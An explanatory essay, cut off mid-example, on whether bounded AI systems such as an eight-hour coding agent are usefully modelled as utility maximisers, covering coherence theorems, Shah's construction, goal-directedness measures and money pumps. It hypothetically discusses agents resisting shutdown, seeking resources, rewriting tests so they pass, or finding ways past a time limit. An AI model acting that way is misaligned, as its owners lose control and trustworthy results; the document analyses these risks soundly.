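# Do bounded, task-completing AI systems need to be modelled as utility maximisers?

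## Bounded AI services and the utility-maximiser model

A utility maximiser is an agent that picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value to the agent of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Many writers on AI risk treat any sufficiently capable system as a utility maximiser, and argue that it will seek resources, resist shutdown and protect its goals from change, almost regardless of what those goals are. The engineer Eric Drexler (2019) rejected this assumption in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that very capable AI can consist of systems that each finish a limited task, and that the utility model adds little to understanding them.

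Take a coding agent: a language model that can open files, edit them and run commands. Its owner hands it a faulty program, eight hours and a fixed computing budget. When the time or the budget runs out, the agent delivers whatever it has and the run ends. Jobs of this size are realistic. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, puts the time horizon of AI systems on a suite of software tasks at about sixteen hours as of May 2026, which means that they still succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. (The measure is human working time; the agent itself may need much less.)

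A translation system is a fixed function from text to text that carries nothing over from one sentence to the next, so it is hard to see what it could be pursuing. An agent told to run a business indefinitely looks a good deal like the maximiser of the theory, because its job has no end point and more money or time would nearly always help. The coding agent falls between these two, because it changes plans and works around obstacles such as failing tests over hundreds of steps, but stops at the end of its task.

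### Service, episode, stability

Drexler's claim concerns what he calls "stable, episodic service-providers", and that phrase packs together three properties that can come apart.

Rohin Shah's summary of *Reframing Superintelligence* defines an AI service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. The forum LessWrong contrasts this with an agent that carries out open-ended goals over an unbounded period. The coding agent is a service because it works on one program, with one budget, for eight hours. A system can therefore be both a service and an agent, and Shah counts agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with numerical scores) as services when their training runs in separate episodes. The broader term "task system" covers any AI that people build and run to complete assigned tasks, whether or not it is also an agent.

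An episode is one run of a task from start to finish, after which the developers reset the system or score its result. A stable system is one whose trained parameters, the numbers set by training inside the network, do not change while it works. Improvements come from a separate development process, which releases a new version. Drexler summarises this as "stable systems build stable systems". He sees a practical advantage in this approach, because a product that does not alter itself in use is easier to test extensively beforehand.

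The translator has all three properties. The business agent could run on a language model with frozen parameters, which would make it stable even though its task is unbounded. If a coding agent retrained itself on the faulty program during its eight hours, it would still be a service and its run would still be an episode, but the agent would not be stable. An agent told to prove a theorem with no limit on time or machines is not a service, but its run is an episode because it has a natural end.

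A system can also be scored on each task without being reset between tasks. If the coding agent keeps a file of notes from one job to the next, it is scored at the end of each job but starts the next one with its earlier notes.

Fixed parameters also do not guarantee stable behaviour. Shah reports the argument that a trained system need not keep learning, because developers can switch off the training algorithm and run the resulting system, whose learned behaviour will then stay the same. Shah objects that people who worry about such agents are thinking of systems that learn or plan while they run, and that a system with fixed parameters can do this too if it has access to an external memory. This objection applies to the coding agent. Its parameters stay the same for eight hours, but what it does in the seventh hour depends on the files and logs it wrote in the second. The translator avoids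 this problem because it has both fixed parameters and no memory.

### Utility and expected utility

The arithmetic of the utility model is easiest to see with money. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, uses a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Weighting each payoff by its chance gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3, so the bet has an expected monetary value of £3. Expected utility theory keeps the weighting and changes what goes into it. In place of pounds it uses utilities, numbers for how desirable the agent finds each outcome. In place of objective chances, which the agent usually doesn't know, it uses credences, the agent's own degrees of belief. For an action *a*,

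EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world *s*, Cr(*s*) is the agent's credence in that state, and U(*a*, *s*) is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in it. Words like "desirable" and "prefers" need not imply an inner life. Bales reads preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, and for predicting machines that is enough.

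Suppose the coding agent's run can end in a full repair, a workaround that leaves the fault in place, or a broken program. Any three numbers in the right order represent the agent's ranking of these outcomes equally well, so averages of such numbers are meaningless. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), two outcomes with utilities 2 and 4 average 3, which is higher than the 2.5 average of two outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. Changing the 5 to 10, which preserves the ranking, raises the second pair's average to 5, so it now has the higher average.

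Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, fixed the spacing between the numbers by looking at choices among gambles. We can set the utility of the broken program at 0 and that of the full repair at 1. If the agent is indifferent between delivering the workaround for certain and attempting a rewrite with a 3/4 chance of a full repair and a 1/4 chance of a broken program, the two options have the same expected utility. The rewrite has expected utility 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75, so the workaround must have utility 0.75 too. The agent will therefore attempt a rewrite with an 80 per cent chance of success, which has expected utility 0.8, but deliver the workaround if the chance is 70 per cent.

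A utility function assigns numbers of this sort to outcomes to represent an agent's preferences, including its preferences among gambles. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Relabelling the three outcomes 1, 4 and 5 changes none of the agent's choices, since the rewrite with an 80 per cent chance of success now has an expected utility of 4.2, still above the workaround's 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that outcomes therefore have no absolute utility, and that comparing utilities between agents requires further assumptions.

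### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The example simply assumed that the agent ranks gambles by expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, in 1944, derived this from conditions on preferences alone. Call any assignment of probabilities to outcomes a lottery. Their theorem, in its usual modern form, needs four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
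- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C with a high enough chance of A is better than B, and some gamble with a high enough chance of C is worse than B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it still does after someone mixes the same chance of the same third thing into both.

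Independence is the least obvious of these, and people often violate it. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave a well-known example in *AI Alignment*, a 2016 MIRI talk. Most people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. But the second choice is the same as the first, preceded by a coin flip in which tails pays nothing, so under independence their preference should not reverse.

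If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent likes one lottery at least as much as another exactly when the first lottery's expected utility is at least as high. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

This is a strong result about preferences, but it establishes little about machines, partly because it applies only to agents that satisfy the axioms and does not show that any actual system does. Even for people, completeness is contentious, since many philosophers think that rationality does not require a view on how every pair of options compares. The claim that capable agents will satisfy the axioms rests on a separate argument, usually that agents who violate them will accept trades that leave them with a sure loss.

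The theorem also doesn't establish how the agent works internally. Bales distinguishes computing expected utilities from acting as if one did, and the theorem supports only the claim that the agent does the latter. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) illustrates the difference with a hospital administrator who funds everything that costs less than $500,000 per life saved, turns down everything above $600,000, and faces no options in between. The administrator's choices fit a price of $510,000 per life as well as one of $590,000, and the administrator may never have thought of a price at all. Likewise, the coding agent's network may contain nothing that corresponds to 0.75.

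For task systems the largest gap is probably the content of the utility function. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) assumes an expected utility maximiser and notes that this is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes whatever. An "outcome" might be the state of one program when the eight hours are up, or the state of the world a century later. The theorem holds for both, and only the second would obviously give an agent reasons to meddle with things outside its job. (Drexler points out that even an agent that never acts satisfies the axioms.)

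The classical picture also assumes unlimited computation. Levine calls this a serious drawback, because updating beliefs exactly takes a great deal of computation and the number of possible futures grows exponentially. Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but suggests that humans might be unable to spot the lapses of a much more powerful machine, which would then still look coherent to them. Even if this reply holds for a superintelligence, it applies less well to a coding agent whose owner can find its mistakes in the logs.

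### How the dispute began

The utility maximiser entered the theory of advanced AI through an argument about self-improvement. Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, held that self-improving systems converge on an architecture from von Neumann's work in microeconomics. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, gives the reasoning. Rivals in a market or an ecosystem punish only the irrationalities they can currently exploit, but a machine that inspects its own design would have reason to remove every irrationality its resources allowed it to remove, and would end up as a rational economic agent. Even a chess robot, he warned, would then resist being turned off. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, credited Omohundro with the underlying idea, objected to the word "drives", and restated the idea as a thesis about the reasons an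 intelligent agent's goals give it. Yudkowsky argued more generally in the 2016 talk that once an agent is advanced enough to have lost its visibly self-defeating behaviour, it will behave as if it had consistent utilities, whatever method produced it. He deliberately chose a modest goal, filling a single cauldron, as his example of one that goes wrong.

Drexler started from how people make AI. Researchers pick a problem, develop a system that solves it, test it and release it, and as AI improves, more of this research and development becomes automated. The end point, which he called comprehensive AI services, is a collection of systems that can together do any task, including building new services. Nothing in it has to be an agent that rewrites itself, although agents can be among the products. He thought the rational-agent model carried over from biology the assumptions that an intelligent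 system exists continuously, learns from its own experience and pursues goals in the world at large. Organisms need these traits, but he listed continuous existence, self-modification and agency directed at the world as optional in engineered systems. He warned that combinations of services could produce dangerous agents by design or by accident.

Drexler conceded that if one regards a service as an agent, it is at least reasonable to treat the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions as a standard for doing the job optimally. Shah goes further and thinks it likely that each service is well described as a rational agent with a bounded utility function. Both sides could therefore agree that a coding agent maximises something, such as the quality of the program at the end of the run. But Drexler denied that much follows from this, or that it helps to picture the agent as optimising the future of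 the world.

Both camps also rely on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, so a brilliant machine could care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. If the coding agent has goals at all, the repair might be its final goal, and it runs the test suite because that helps with the repair. Running this particular test suite helps with little else. An instrumental subgoal is something an agent seeks because it would help with a great many final goals, as more computing power, continued operation and unchanged goals would.

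Bostrom used the orthogonality thesis to warn that a superintelligence need not share human values. Drexler used it to argue that, if any goal can go with any level of intelligence, a highly intelligent system can have a goal that ends when its task is done. That inference seems sound, but it shows only that highly capable bounded systems are possible. Bostrom cautioned that the thesis doesn't make it easy in practice to give a system the goal one wants. The thesis also doesn't establish which goals a given training method will tend to produce.

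### Three senses of "need"

Whether task systems need to be modelled as utility maximisers depends on what "need" means, and people in this debate have used the word in at least three senses.

If logic requires us to model a coding agent as a utility maximiser, then the model must fit anything the agent could do. The worry is that calling the agent a maximiser would then not rule out any behaviour, and so would not help us predict what it will do next.

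Competence may push systems towards utility maximisation. This is a causal claim, and the push could be weak or a system could resist it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) takes roughly this view. It argues that coherence arguments do not show that advanced AI must satisfy the axioms, but do suggest some pressure in that direction, at least for systems that are already a little goal-directed, meaning that they steer towards some kind of outcome across varied circumstances. For the coding agent, the question is whether years of selection for better repairs would bring it closer to being a maximiser, and if so, what it would maximise.

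Bales treats the claim that the utility-maximiser model predicts better than its rivals as a separate premise, since a system could fit the model perfectly and the fit could still be useless for forecasting. Levine sets out one rival from neuroscience, in which an agent has no separate utility function and acts to bring about the observations it "expects". A simpler rival is a description of the task, the training and the limits on the run. With ten minutes of the eight hours left and the tests still failing, the agent might hand over the workaround, report failure, rewrite the tests so that they pass, or look for a way to get more time. A model of task systems is useful to the extent that the owner can use it to predict which of these the agent will do.

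## Being describable as a utility maximiser and being one

Suppose the coding agent has ten minutes left and the tests are still failing. Knowing that its behaviour satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms would do very little to help its owner predict what it will do, because almost any behaviour fits the axioms if we can choose the outcomes and utilities after seeing the behaviour.

### Systems that satisfy the axioms trivially

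An agent breaks the axioms only by making choices that no utility function could fit. Drexler lists three agents that never do so. The first takes no actions, so it makes no choices that could conflict. The second values all outcomes equally. Its utility function could assign 5 to every outcome, so every action has an expected utility of 5 and is optimal. The third acts only once, so it has no other choice to be inconsistent with.

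The agent that does nothing would be commercially useless. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* regards a system with a uniform utility function, which values every outcome equally, as having in effect no final goals, and doubts that it is an agent at all. The coding agent doesn't much resemble such a system either. Indifference between outcomes is compatible with both repairing programs and wrecking them, so it could not explain why the coding agent repairs so many.

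The agent that acts once is closer to real products such as the translation system, which handles each text separately. Drexler argues that the outputs of such a fixed function cannot violate the axioms, however much knowledge and reasoning go into them. A superhuman translator would then be perfectly rational in the von Neumann–Morgenstern sense, but this would imply nothing about how it acts on the wider world.

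This seems right about translation, but a fixed function can still violate transitivity. If its inputs were pairs of options, it could pick A over B, B over C and C over A, even without any memory. The translator avoids this because its inputs are texts to translate, not outcomes to choose between.

The coding agent makes hundreds of choices in a run, and in the sixth hour it could undo an edit it made in the second. Even if we treat the whole run as a single act that produces one finished program, the owner can run the same frozen network on a thousand programs and compare what it does. A system that acts once per episode therefore still makes many choices that the owner can check for consistency.

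### Shah's construction

In 2018 Rohin Shah showed how to describe any system as an expected utility maximiser. A system's history is everything it has observed and done so far, and its policy is the rule that fixes its next action after each possible history. Shah's utility function assigns, after each history, 1 to the action that the system's actual policy prescribes and 0 to every other action. The system gets 1 at every step, which is the highest possible utility, so it maximises this function.

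One commenter pointed out that if some actions end the run early, a system might score higher by departing from the policy once, so that it stays in operation and collects more points later. Scoring whole histories fixes this, with a history getting 1 if the system follows its actual policy throughout and 0 otherwise.

A simplified version of the coding agent takes two steps, and at each step it either runs the tests (T) or edits the program (E). The possible histories are TT, TE, ET and EE. If the agent tests and then edits, the recipe gives U(TE) = 1 and U(TT) = U(ET) = U(EE) = 0. If it edits twice, the recipe gives U(EE) = 1 and U = 0 for the other histories.

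Describing the agent this way doesn't help us predict its next step. Once we have watched it run the tests, the function with U(TE) = 1 fits what we have seen and implies that an edit comes next, but the function with U(TT) = 1 fits equally well and implies another test. We can choose between them only by watching the second step, which is the one we wanted to predict. The same is true of the full-sized agent in its last ten minutes, because whatever it does then, some utility function makes that the best choice.

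Shah's example is a robot that only twitches. It maximises a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches, but it isn't trying to twitch, and it wouldn't protect its power supply so that it could twitch tomorrow. If it breaks down, the same way of constructing utility functions implies that it must have been maximising one that favoured breaking down at that moment.

### Utility over outcomes

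An obvious objection is that Shah's recipe scores the system's own actions, whereas people who talk about coherent agents usually mean preferences over states of the world, such as whether the program works at the end. Suppose that, in the two-step example, one edit repairs a broken program, a second edit undoes the repair, and testing changes nothing. TE and ET then both end in a working program, while TT and EE both end in a broken one. A utility function over final programs has to give TE and ET the same score, so it can't give 1 to TE alone.

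Requiring the utility function to depend only on outcomes rules out less than it seems to. An agent that edits a program twice and leaves it broken still maximises a utility function over final programs, one that gives 1 to a broken program and 0 to a working one. Every run ends in some state, and we can always score that state highest. The constant utility function of Drexler's indifferent agent also depends only on outcomes, and it fits any behaviour.

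The model starts to rule out behaviour once we also look at a second situation, in which the same agent is given a program that already works. If the agent repaired the broken program but now breaks the working one with a single edit, no utility function over final programs fits both runs, except the indifferent one. If the first run showed that the agent prefers working programs, we can predict that it will leave this one working, and the second run could show that prediction to be wrong.

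Shah's recipe already starts from knowledge of what the agent *would* do in other situations, so that knowledge is not enough by itself. If the two-step agent can see whether the tests pass, its policy must now settle four things: what it does first, after a pass, after a failure, and after an edit. With two actions available each time, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible policies, and the recipe supplies a utility function for every one. If we know the whole policy, we can predict everything the agent does from the policy alone, and the utility function adds nothing.

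So how informative the model is depends mostly on how coarsely we describe the outcomes. The theorem doesn't determine how coarse the description should be, because it applies equally well to complete histories and to final states. Shah accepts that coarse outcomes make the model informative, but doubts that "states of the world" are coarse enough unless they include only features that people care about.

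Leaving out the history is also a problem when we model task systems. The agent that repairs a broken program and breaks a working one looks incoherent if we consider only the final programs. If its owner told it to make exactly one edit, it was following instructions. Owners often give instructions about how to do a task, such as not to open the customer database, and the finished program may not show whether the agent obeyed.

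Some defenders of the utility model reply that training scores systems on their results, and would therefore remove arbitrary preferences about histories. That may well be true, but it is a claim about what training does to a system, and it needs separate evidence.

### Short utility functions

Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's logic but thought it missed a connection between utility functions and goals. Fernandez proposed that a system is goal-directed when treating it as a maximiser is the most efficient way to predict it. The twitching robot isn't goal-directed by this definition, because one line of code that prints "twitch" over and over is enough to predict it. A program that modelled the world, worked out the consequences of every possible twitch and picked the ones that a suitable utility function favours would be far longer and predict no better. A chess program does count as goal-directed,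 because it is much quicker to predict its moves by asking which would help it win than by working through its code by hand.

This deals with the problem of arbitrary utility functions fairly well. The theorem is partly about describing preferences concisely. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs to choose between, and ten utilities are enough to describe the choices in all of them, as well as choices between gambles over those outcomes. Shah's function is no more concise than the policy, because writing it down means writing down the policy. "Prefers working programs", by contrast, is a short description that might cover thousands of the coding agent's runs.

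Shah objected that efficiency depends on the observer. Some of his relatives predict their laptops best by treating them as pursuing goals, but that gives them no reason to worry that the laptops will take over the world. One answer is that the supposed danger depends on how powerful an optimiser the best model describes, not on goal-directedness alone, which a mouse also has. It is also hard to check whether the maximiser model predicts a system well in dangerous situations, because we would first need to know what the system does in them, which is what we wanted to find out.

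Fernandez's proposal resembles the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires when this helps to predict its behaviour. Levine considers the stance increasingly useful for AI agents, though not for calculators or compilers. When an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. The stance is probably useful for the coding agent too, but not for the translator, which is more like a compiler.

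### Formal measures of goal-directedness

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a rule that maps its inputs directly to outputs, and an "agent" by a utility function that it optimises, with some rate of mistakes. An observer who starts with even odds between the two and then watches the system act should conclude that

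P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Here M_g is the probability of the observed actions, averaged over all the agent descriptions, and M_d is the same average over the device descriptions.

A falling stone could be described as an agent that "wants" to reach the ground, but unlike Newton's laws, that description doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description ("heat when it is too cold") is about as simple as the goal-based one ("keep the room near this temperature"). AlphaGo's policy network picks Go moves without searching ahead, but a mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. So a system with frozen parameters and no explicit planning can still be worth describing as an agent.

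Orseau and colleagues tried their method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the natural logarithm of the probability of its path was −11.31 under the agent descriptions and −18.16 under the device descriptions. The difference of 6.85 gives odds of about 940 to 1, or a probability of 0.999, that the triangle was an agent. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device descriptions fit its path far better. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, where 36 would have been enough, the method still classified it as an agent because the balloon was hard to reach.

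The result also depended on which kinds of agents the observer considered. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. When the observer considered only agents that keep a single goal throughout, the triangle was better explained as a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed for agents that occasionally switch goals, it was much better explained as an agent. An observer of the coding agent, which drops one plan for another many times in a run, would need to make a similar allowance.

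MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead ask how much better we predict a system by assuming that it pursues a particular utility function than by guessing at random. For a single decision *d* among *n* actions in a situation *s*, their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, comes to

MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)],

where π_β(*d* | *s*) is proportional to exp(β × E[U | *d*, *s*]).

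The function π_β describes the behaviour we would expect from an imperfect maximiser of U. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more reliably. The outer average is over the system's actual behaviour. When there are several decisions, we sum their terms, and the imperfect maximiser also takes later steps into account.

Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or its right. Getting the cheese has utility +1 and missing it −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best fit is β = log 2, because π_β then also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log(1/2) = −0.69 for random guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between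 two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0.

If U could depend on the mouse's own movements, any mouse with a fixed routine would get the top score, which is Shah's construction in another form. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goal-directedness towards chosen variables that exclude the actions, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. They note that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very insightful. For the coding agent, the sensible variable would be the state of the program, not the commands it types.

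Success at an easy task is also little evidence that an agent was aiming for it. In one of their experiments, an agent had to reach a goal region in a grid beside a cliff. As the researchers enlarged the region from one square to four, the score for that goal fell, even though the agent's behaviour remained optimal. Similarly, if almost any edit would make the tests pass, the coding agent's success is weak evidence that it was trying to pass them.

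One of their theorems makes it hard to show that an agent's goals stop at the end of its task. Suppose the coding agent can influence next week's events only through the program it delivers tonight. Then it scores at least as high for goal-directedness towards tonight's program as towards next week's events. So we should expect a high score for the program whether the agent cares only about the repair or wants it for the sake of something later. To tell these cases apart, we would have to measure the later variable as well, and we might not think of it.

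*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that measures like this capture only how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. Some of its examples are not very troubling for the measure. In one, a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. The measure scores this mouse zero for cheese, which seems right, since its behaviour is no evidence of whether it is pursuing cheese.

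Their worry about how finely to specify a goal is more serious. A tennis player who wins may have wanted to win, or to win by a certain margin. If the coding agent has only ever made tests pass by repairing programs, "make the tests pass" and "repair the program" fit its record equally well. The two goals predict different behaviour once the agent can rewrite the tests, and that is when the owner would like to know which one it has. MacDermott and colleagues concede that their measure applies to the circumstances they observe, and that a spurious goal may fit there but not elsewhere.

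### Predicting a maximiser in a new situation

Even if a system maximises expected utility and we know its utility function, we may be unable to predict its choices, because they also depend on what it believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how well an observer can predict such a system from its behaviour. They assume that the system acts on an internal model of cause and effect, and that this model is correct about the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it.

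Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. They construct two internal models that agree on everything the observer could have seen. In both, A works for 40 per cent of patients and B for 60 per cent, so the AI chooses B. Now it meets patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Under one model, A works for 20 per cent of these patients and B for 80 per cent. Under the other, A works for 80 per cent and B for 40 per cent. The AI will prescribe B if it has the first model and A if it has the second, and the observer cannot tell from its past behaviour which one it has.

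Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can use past behaviour to rule out a decision after a change like this. Roughly, it helps if the new condition was already common in the old environment. If the observer knows only that something about certain variables will change, but not how, they can never rule out any decision. The problem also gets harder if the AI has learned to pursue a stand-in for the intended utility, because the observer then needs to know how closely the two are related.

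These are limits on what behaviour alone can show. Observing the system in several environments narrows the range of possible choices, and knowing what causes what can narrow it further. The limits still matter for testing task systems. An owner might watch the coding agent for months on a machine where nothing could extend its eight hours, then move it to one where a certain command could. Even if the owner were sure that the agent maximised the quality of the final program, they would not know what it believed the command would do.

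### From description to danger

Some later reviewers of Shah's argument thought he had refuted a claim nobody had made. They read Yudkowsky as assuming an agent that is already goal-directed and arguing that expected utility is the right mathematics for it. Shah agreed that this was a different claim, but said readers came away from Yudkowsky's talk and essay believing the theorems themselves implied goal-directed agents.

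He added an argument against that belief. If advanced AI is dangerous, it should also be dangerous in a deterministic world whose future it can predict perfectly. There are no gambles in such a world, so the axioms amount to little more than transitivity. It is hard to see how merely satisfying them could make a machine seize resources.

The missing premise is that the system has preferences about outcomes in the world. One reason to expect this of some systems is that developers train them by scoring results. Shah himself came to think that large-scale reinforcement learning was more likely to produce very capable AI than he had supposed, and that such AI would probably, though not certainly, be goal-directed.

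Even if a task system pursues outcomes, the outcome may be only the state of one program at the end of one run. To predict that the coding agent will try to extend its eight hours, we would need reason to think that more time would improve that outcome, that the agent believes it can get more time, and that it doesn't give more weight to staying within its limits. The fact that a utility function fits the agent's past behaviour doesn't establish any of this.

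Shah and one of the reviewers disagreed about how often these further conditions hold. Shah gave Google Maps as an example of a system that plans well and has no tendency to acquire resources. The reviewer replied that Google Maps plans only within a model that its makers gave it, whereas a generally intelligent system builds its own model of the world and can learn that resources would be useful. The coding agent is closer to the generally intelligent system, because it can inspect the machine it runs on and may discover how its owner enforces the time limit.

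## Whether competence forces consistent preferences

Any behaviour fits some utility function, so anyone who predicts that capable agents will become utility maximisers needs a further argument. The usual one is that an agent with conflicting preferences will sometimes make trades that leave it worse off by its own standards. A competent agent would presumably stop making such trades, and its preferences should then fit a utility function.

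To put this more carefully, call a strategy dominated if the agent could have followed another that was better in some respect it cares about and worse in none. The coherence argument then goes:

1. Theorems show that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI agents will not follow dominated strategies.
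3. So we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced AI agents as maximising expected utility.

### Money pumps

Suppose the coding agent can rent any of three kinds of server, P, Q and R. It prefers Q to P, R to Q, and P to R, each time strongly enough to pay a $1 switching fee. It starts with P and $100. It switches to Q and has $99 left, then to R with $98, then back to P with $97. It now has the server it started with and $3 less. Its preferences give it no reason to stop, so it can keep switching until, after 33 rounds, it has $1 left.

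No utility function over servers and money could produce this behaviour. With the money held fixed, the function would have to satisfy U(P) < U(Q) < U(R) < U(P), which is impossible. The strategy is also dominated, because the agent could have stayed on P and kept the $3.

This counts as a loss only if the agent cares about which server it has and how much money is left. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. They end up where they began with less money, but they wanted the trip. An agent that valued the sequence of servers for its own sake, as in Shah's construction, would not count the trades as a loss either.

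An agent with circular preferences can waste resources even if nobody exploits it, though some readers of the debate have wondered whether anyone would bother to money-pump a superintelligence. Suppose the coding agent prefers design B for a module to design A, C to B, and A to C. If each rewrite takes twenty minutes, it can cycle through the designs eight times in its eight hours and deliver the one it started with.

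### The missing theorem

Cyclic preferences are only one way to violate the axioms. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that the coherence argument fails because no theorem establishes its first premise.

Dominated strategies play no part in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which connects four axioms to a utility function, or in two related theorems, one by Leonard Savage and one by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey. "Dutch book" arguments do involve sure losses. If an agent is 60 per cent confident that it will rain and 60 per cent confident that it won't, it will pay 60p for each of two bets that return £1 if they win, and lose 20p whatever the weather. But these arguments constrain the agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, since it does connect undominated policies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's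 preferences are complete and transitive.

The remaining arguments are money pumps, which rest on assumptions of their own. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money pumps for all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in 2022, but his pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. If completeness fails, the case for the other three axioms is also weaker.

Shah thought it an overstatement to say that there are no such theorems. He sketched a small one, showing that if nobody can money-pump an agent, its preferences contain no cycles. He also pointed out that people often omit some of a theorem's assumptions when they state it in English. By the end of the exchange, he and Thornley agreed on the mathematical point that we can represent an agent as an expected utility maximiser if it has complete preferences and never follows a dominated strategy. They still disagreed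 about whether earlier writers had made a serious error by not mentioning completeness.

For predicting AI systems, what matters is whether capable agents will have complete preferences. Theorems that assume completeness can't settle that.

### Preferences with gaps

An agent may have no preference between two options without regarding them as equally good, so its preferences can be incomplete even though it has to do something when it faces those options.

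Suppose the coding agent has found three ways to repair a program. Repair A runs in ten seconds and is hard to read. Repair A− is just as hard to read and takes eleven seconds. Repair B takes a minute and is easy to read. The agent prefers A to A−, but has no preference between A and B or between A− and B.

If the agent were indifferent between A and B, it would prefer B to A−, which is slightly worse than A. It doesn't, so it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap between A and B. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to set U(A) = U(B) = U(A−) and also U(A) > U(A−).

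An observer can test for a gap in an agent's preferences by slightly improving one of the options. If the agent willingly swaps A for B, but then refuses to swap B for a slightly faster version of A, it wasn't indifferent between A and B.

A pump is possible here too. The agent holds A and has no objection to swapping it for B, so it might do so. It might then swap B for A−, ending up with A− when it could have kept A. Unlike in the server pump, the agent's preferences don't compel it to make these swaps. Thornley suggests a simple rule that prevents the loss: the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. After swapping A for B, it would refuse A− and keep B, which it considers no worse than A.

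Suppose the rule forced the agent to choose something it likes less. The agent turned down A earlier and now has to choose between B and C. B is worse than A, so the rule tells it to take C, even though it prefers B. By transitivity, C is also worse than A, so both remaining options are worse than one it gave up. An agent that knew which offers were coming and thought ahead would have kept A. If it didn't know, we can blame the loss on its ignorance rather than its preferences.

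Gustafsson objected that when the agent chooses between B and A−, A is no longer available, so the agent has no reason to care that it turned A down. Thornley replied that he was predicting what advanced agents might do, regardless of what an ideally rational agent would have reason to do. That seems a good enough answer here, because developers can build or train a system to take its past choices into account, and anyone making the coherence argument needs some reason to think they won't.

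Other commenters noticed that the rule gradually fills in the gaps in the agent's preferences. Once the agent has given up A for B, it behaves as if it preferred B to A−. Thornley accepted this, but noted that the agent would behave as if its preferences were complete only after it had turned down a suitable option for every gap, which might take a very long time or never happen. This is even less likely in a system that developers reset after each task, because each reset erases the list of rejected options.

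One critic asked for a realistic example of a powerful, useful system with incomplete preferences. Others suggested systems that leave some options uncompared because comparing every pair would take too many resources, systems that learn from people and pick up the gaps in their preferences, and systems trained to fall back on a default in unfamiliar situations. The coding agent also seems a fair example, because its owner has probably never told it how many seconds of running time a readable program is worth.

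### Whether the gaps would close

John Wentworth once defended incomplete preferences. He suggested picturing an agent with such preferences as a committee of utility maximisers, each with a veto. He later changed his mind, and in *Why Not Subagents?* he and David Lorell argued that such a committee would have reason to complete its preferences.

In one example, two friends, John and David, share a pizza and get a few chances to exchange it for another chosen at random. They swap only if both prefer the new pizza.

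| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. So they never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both would like the result.

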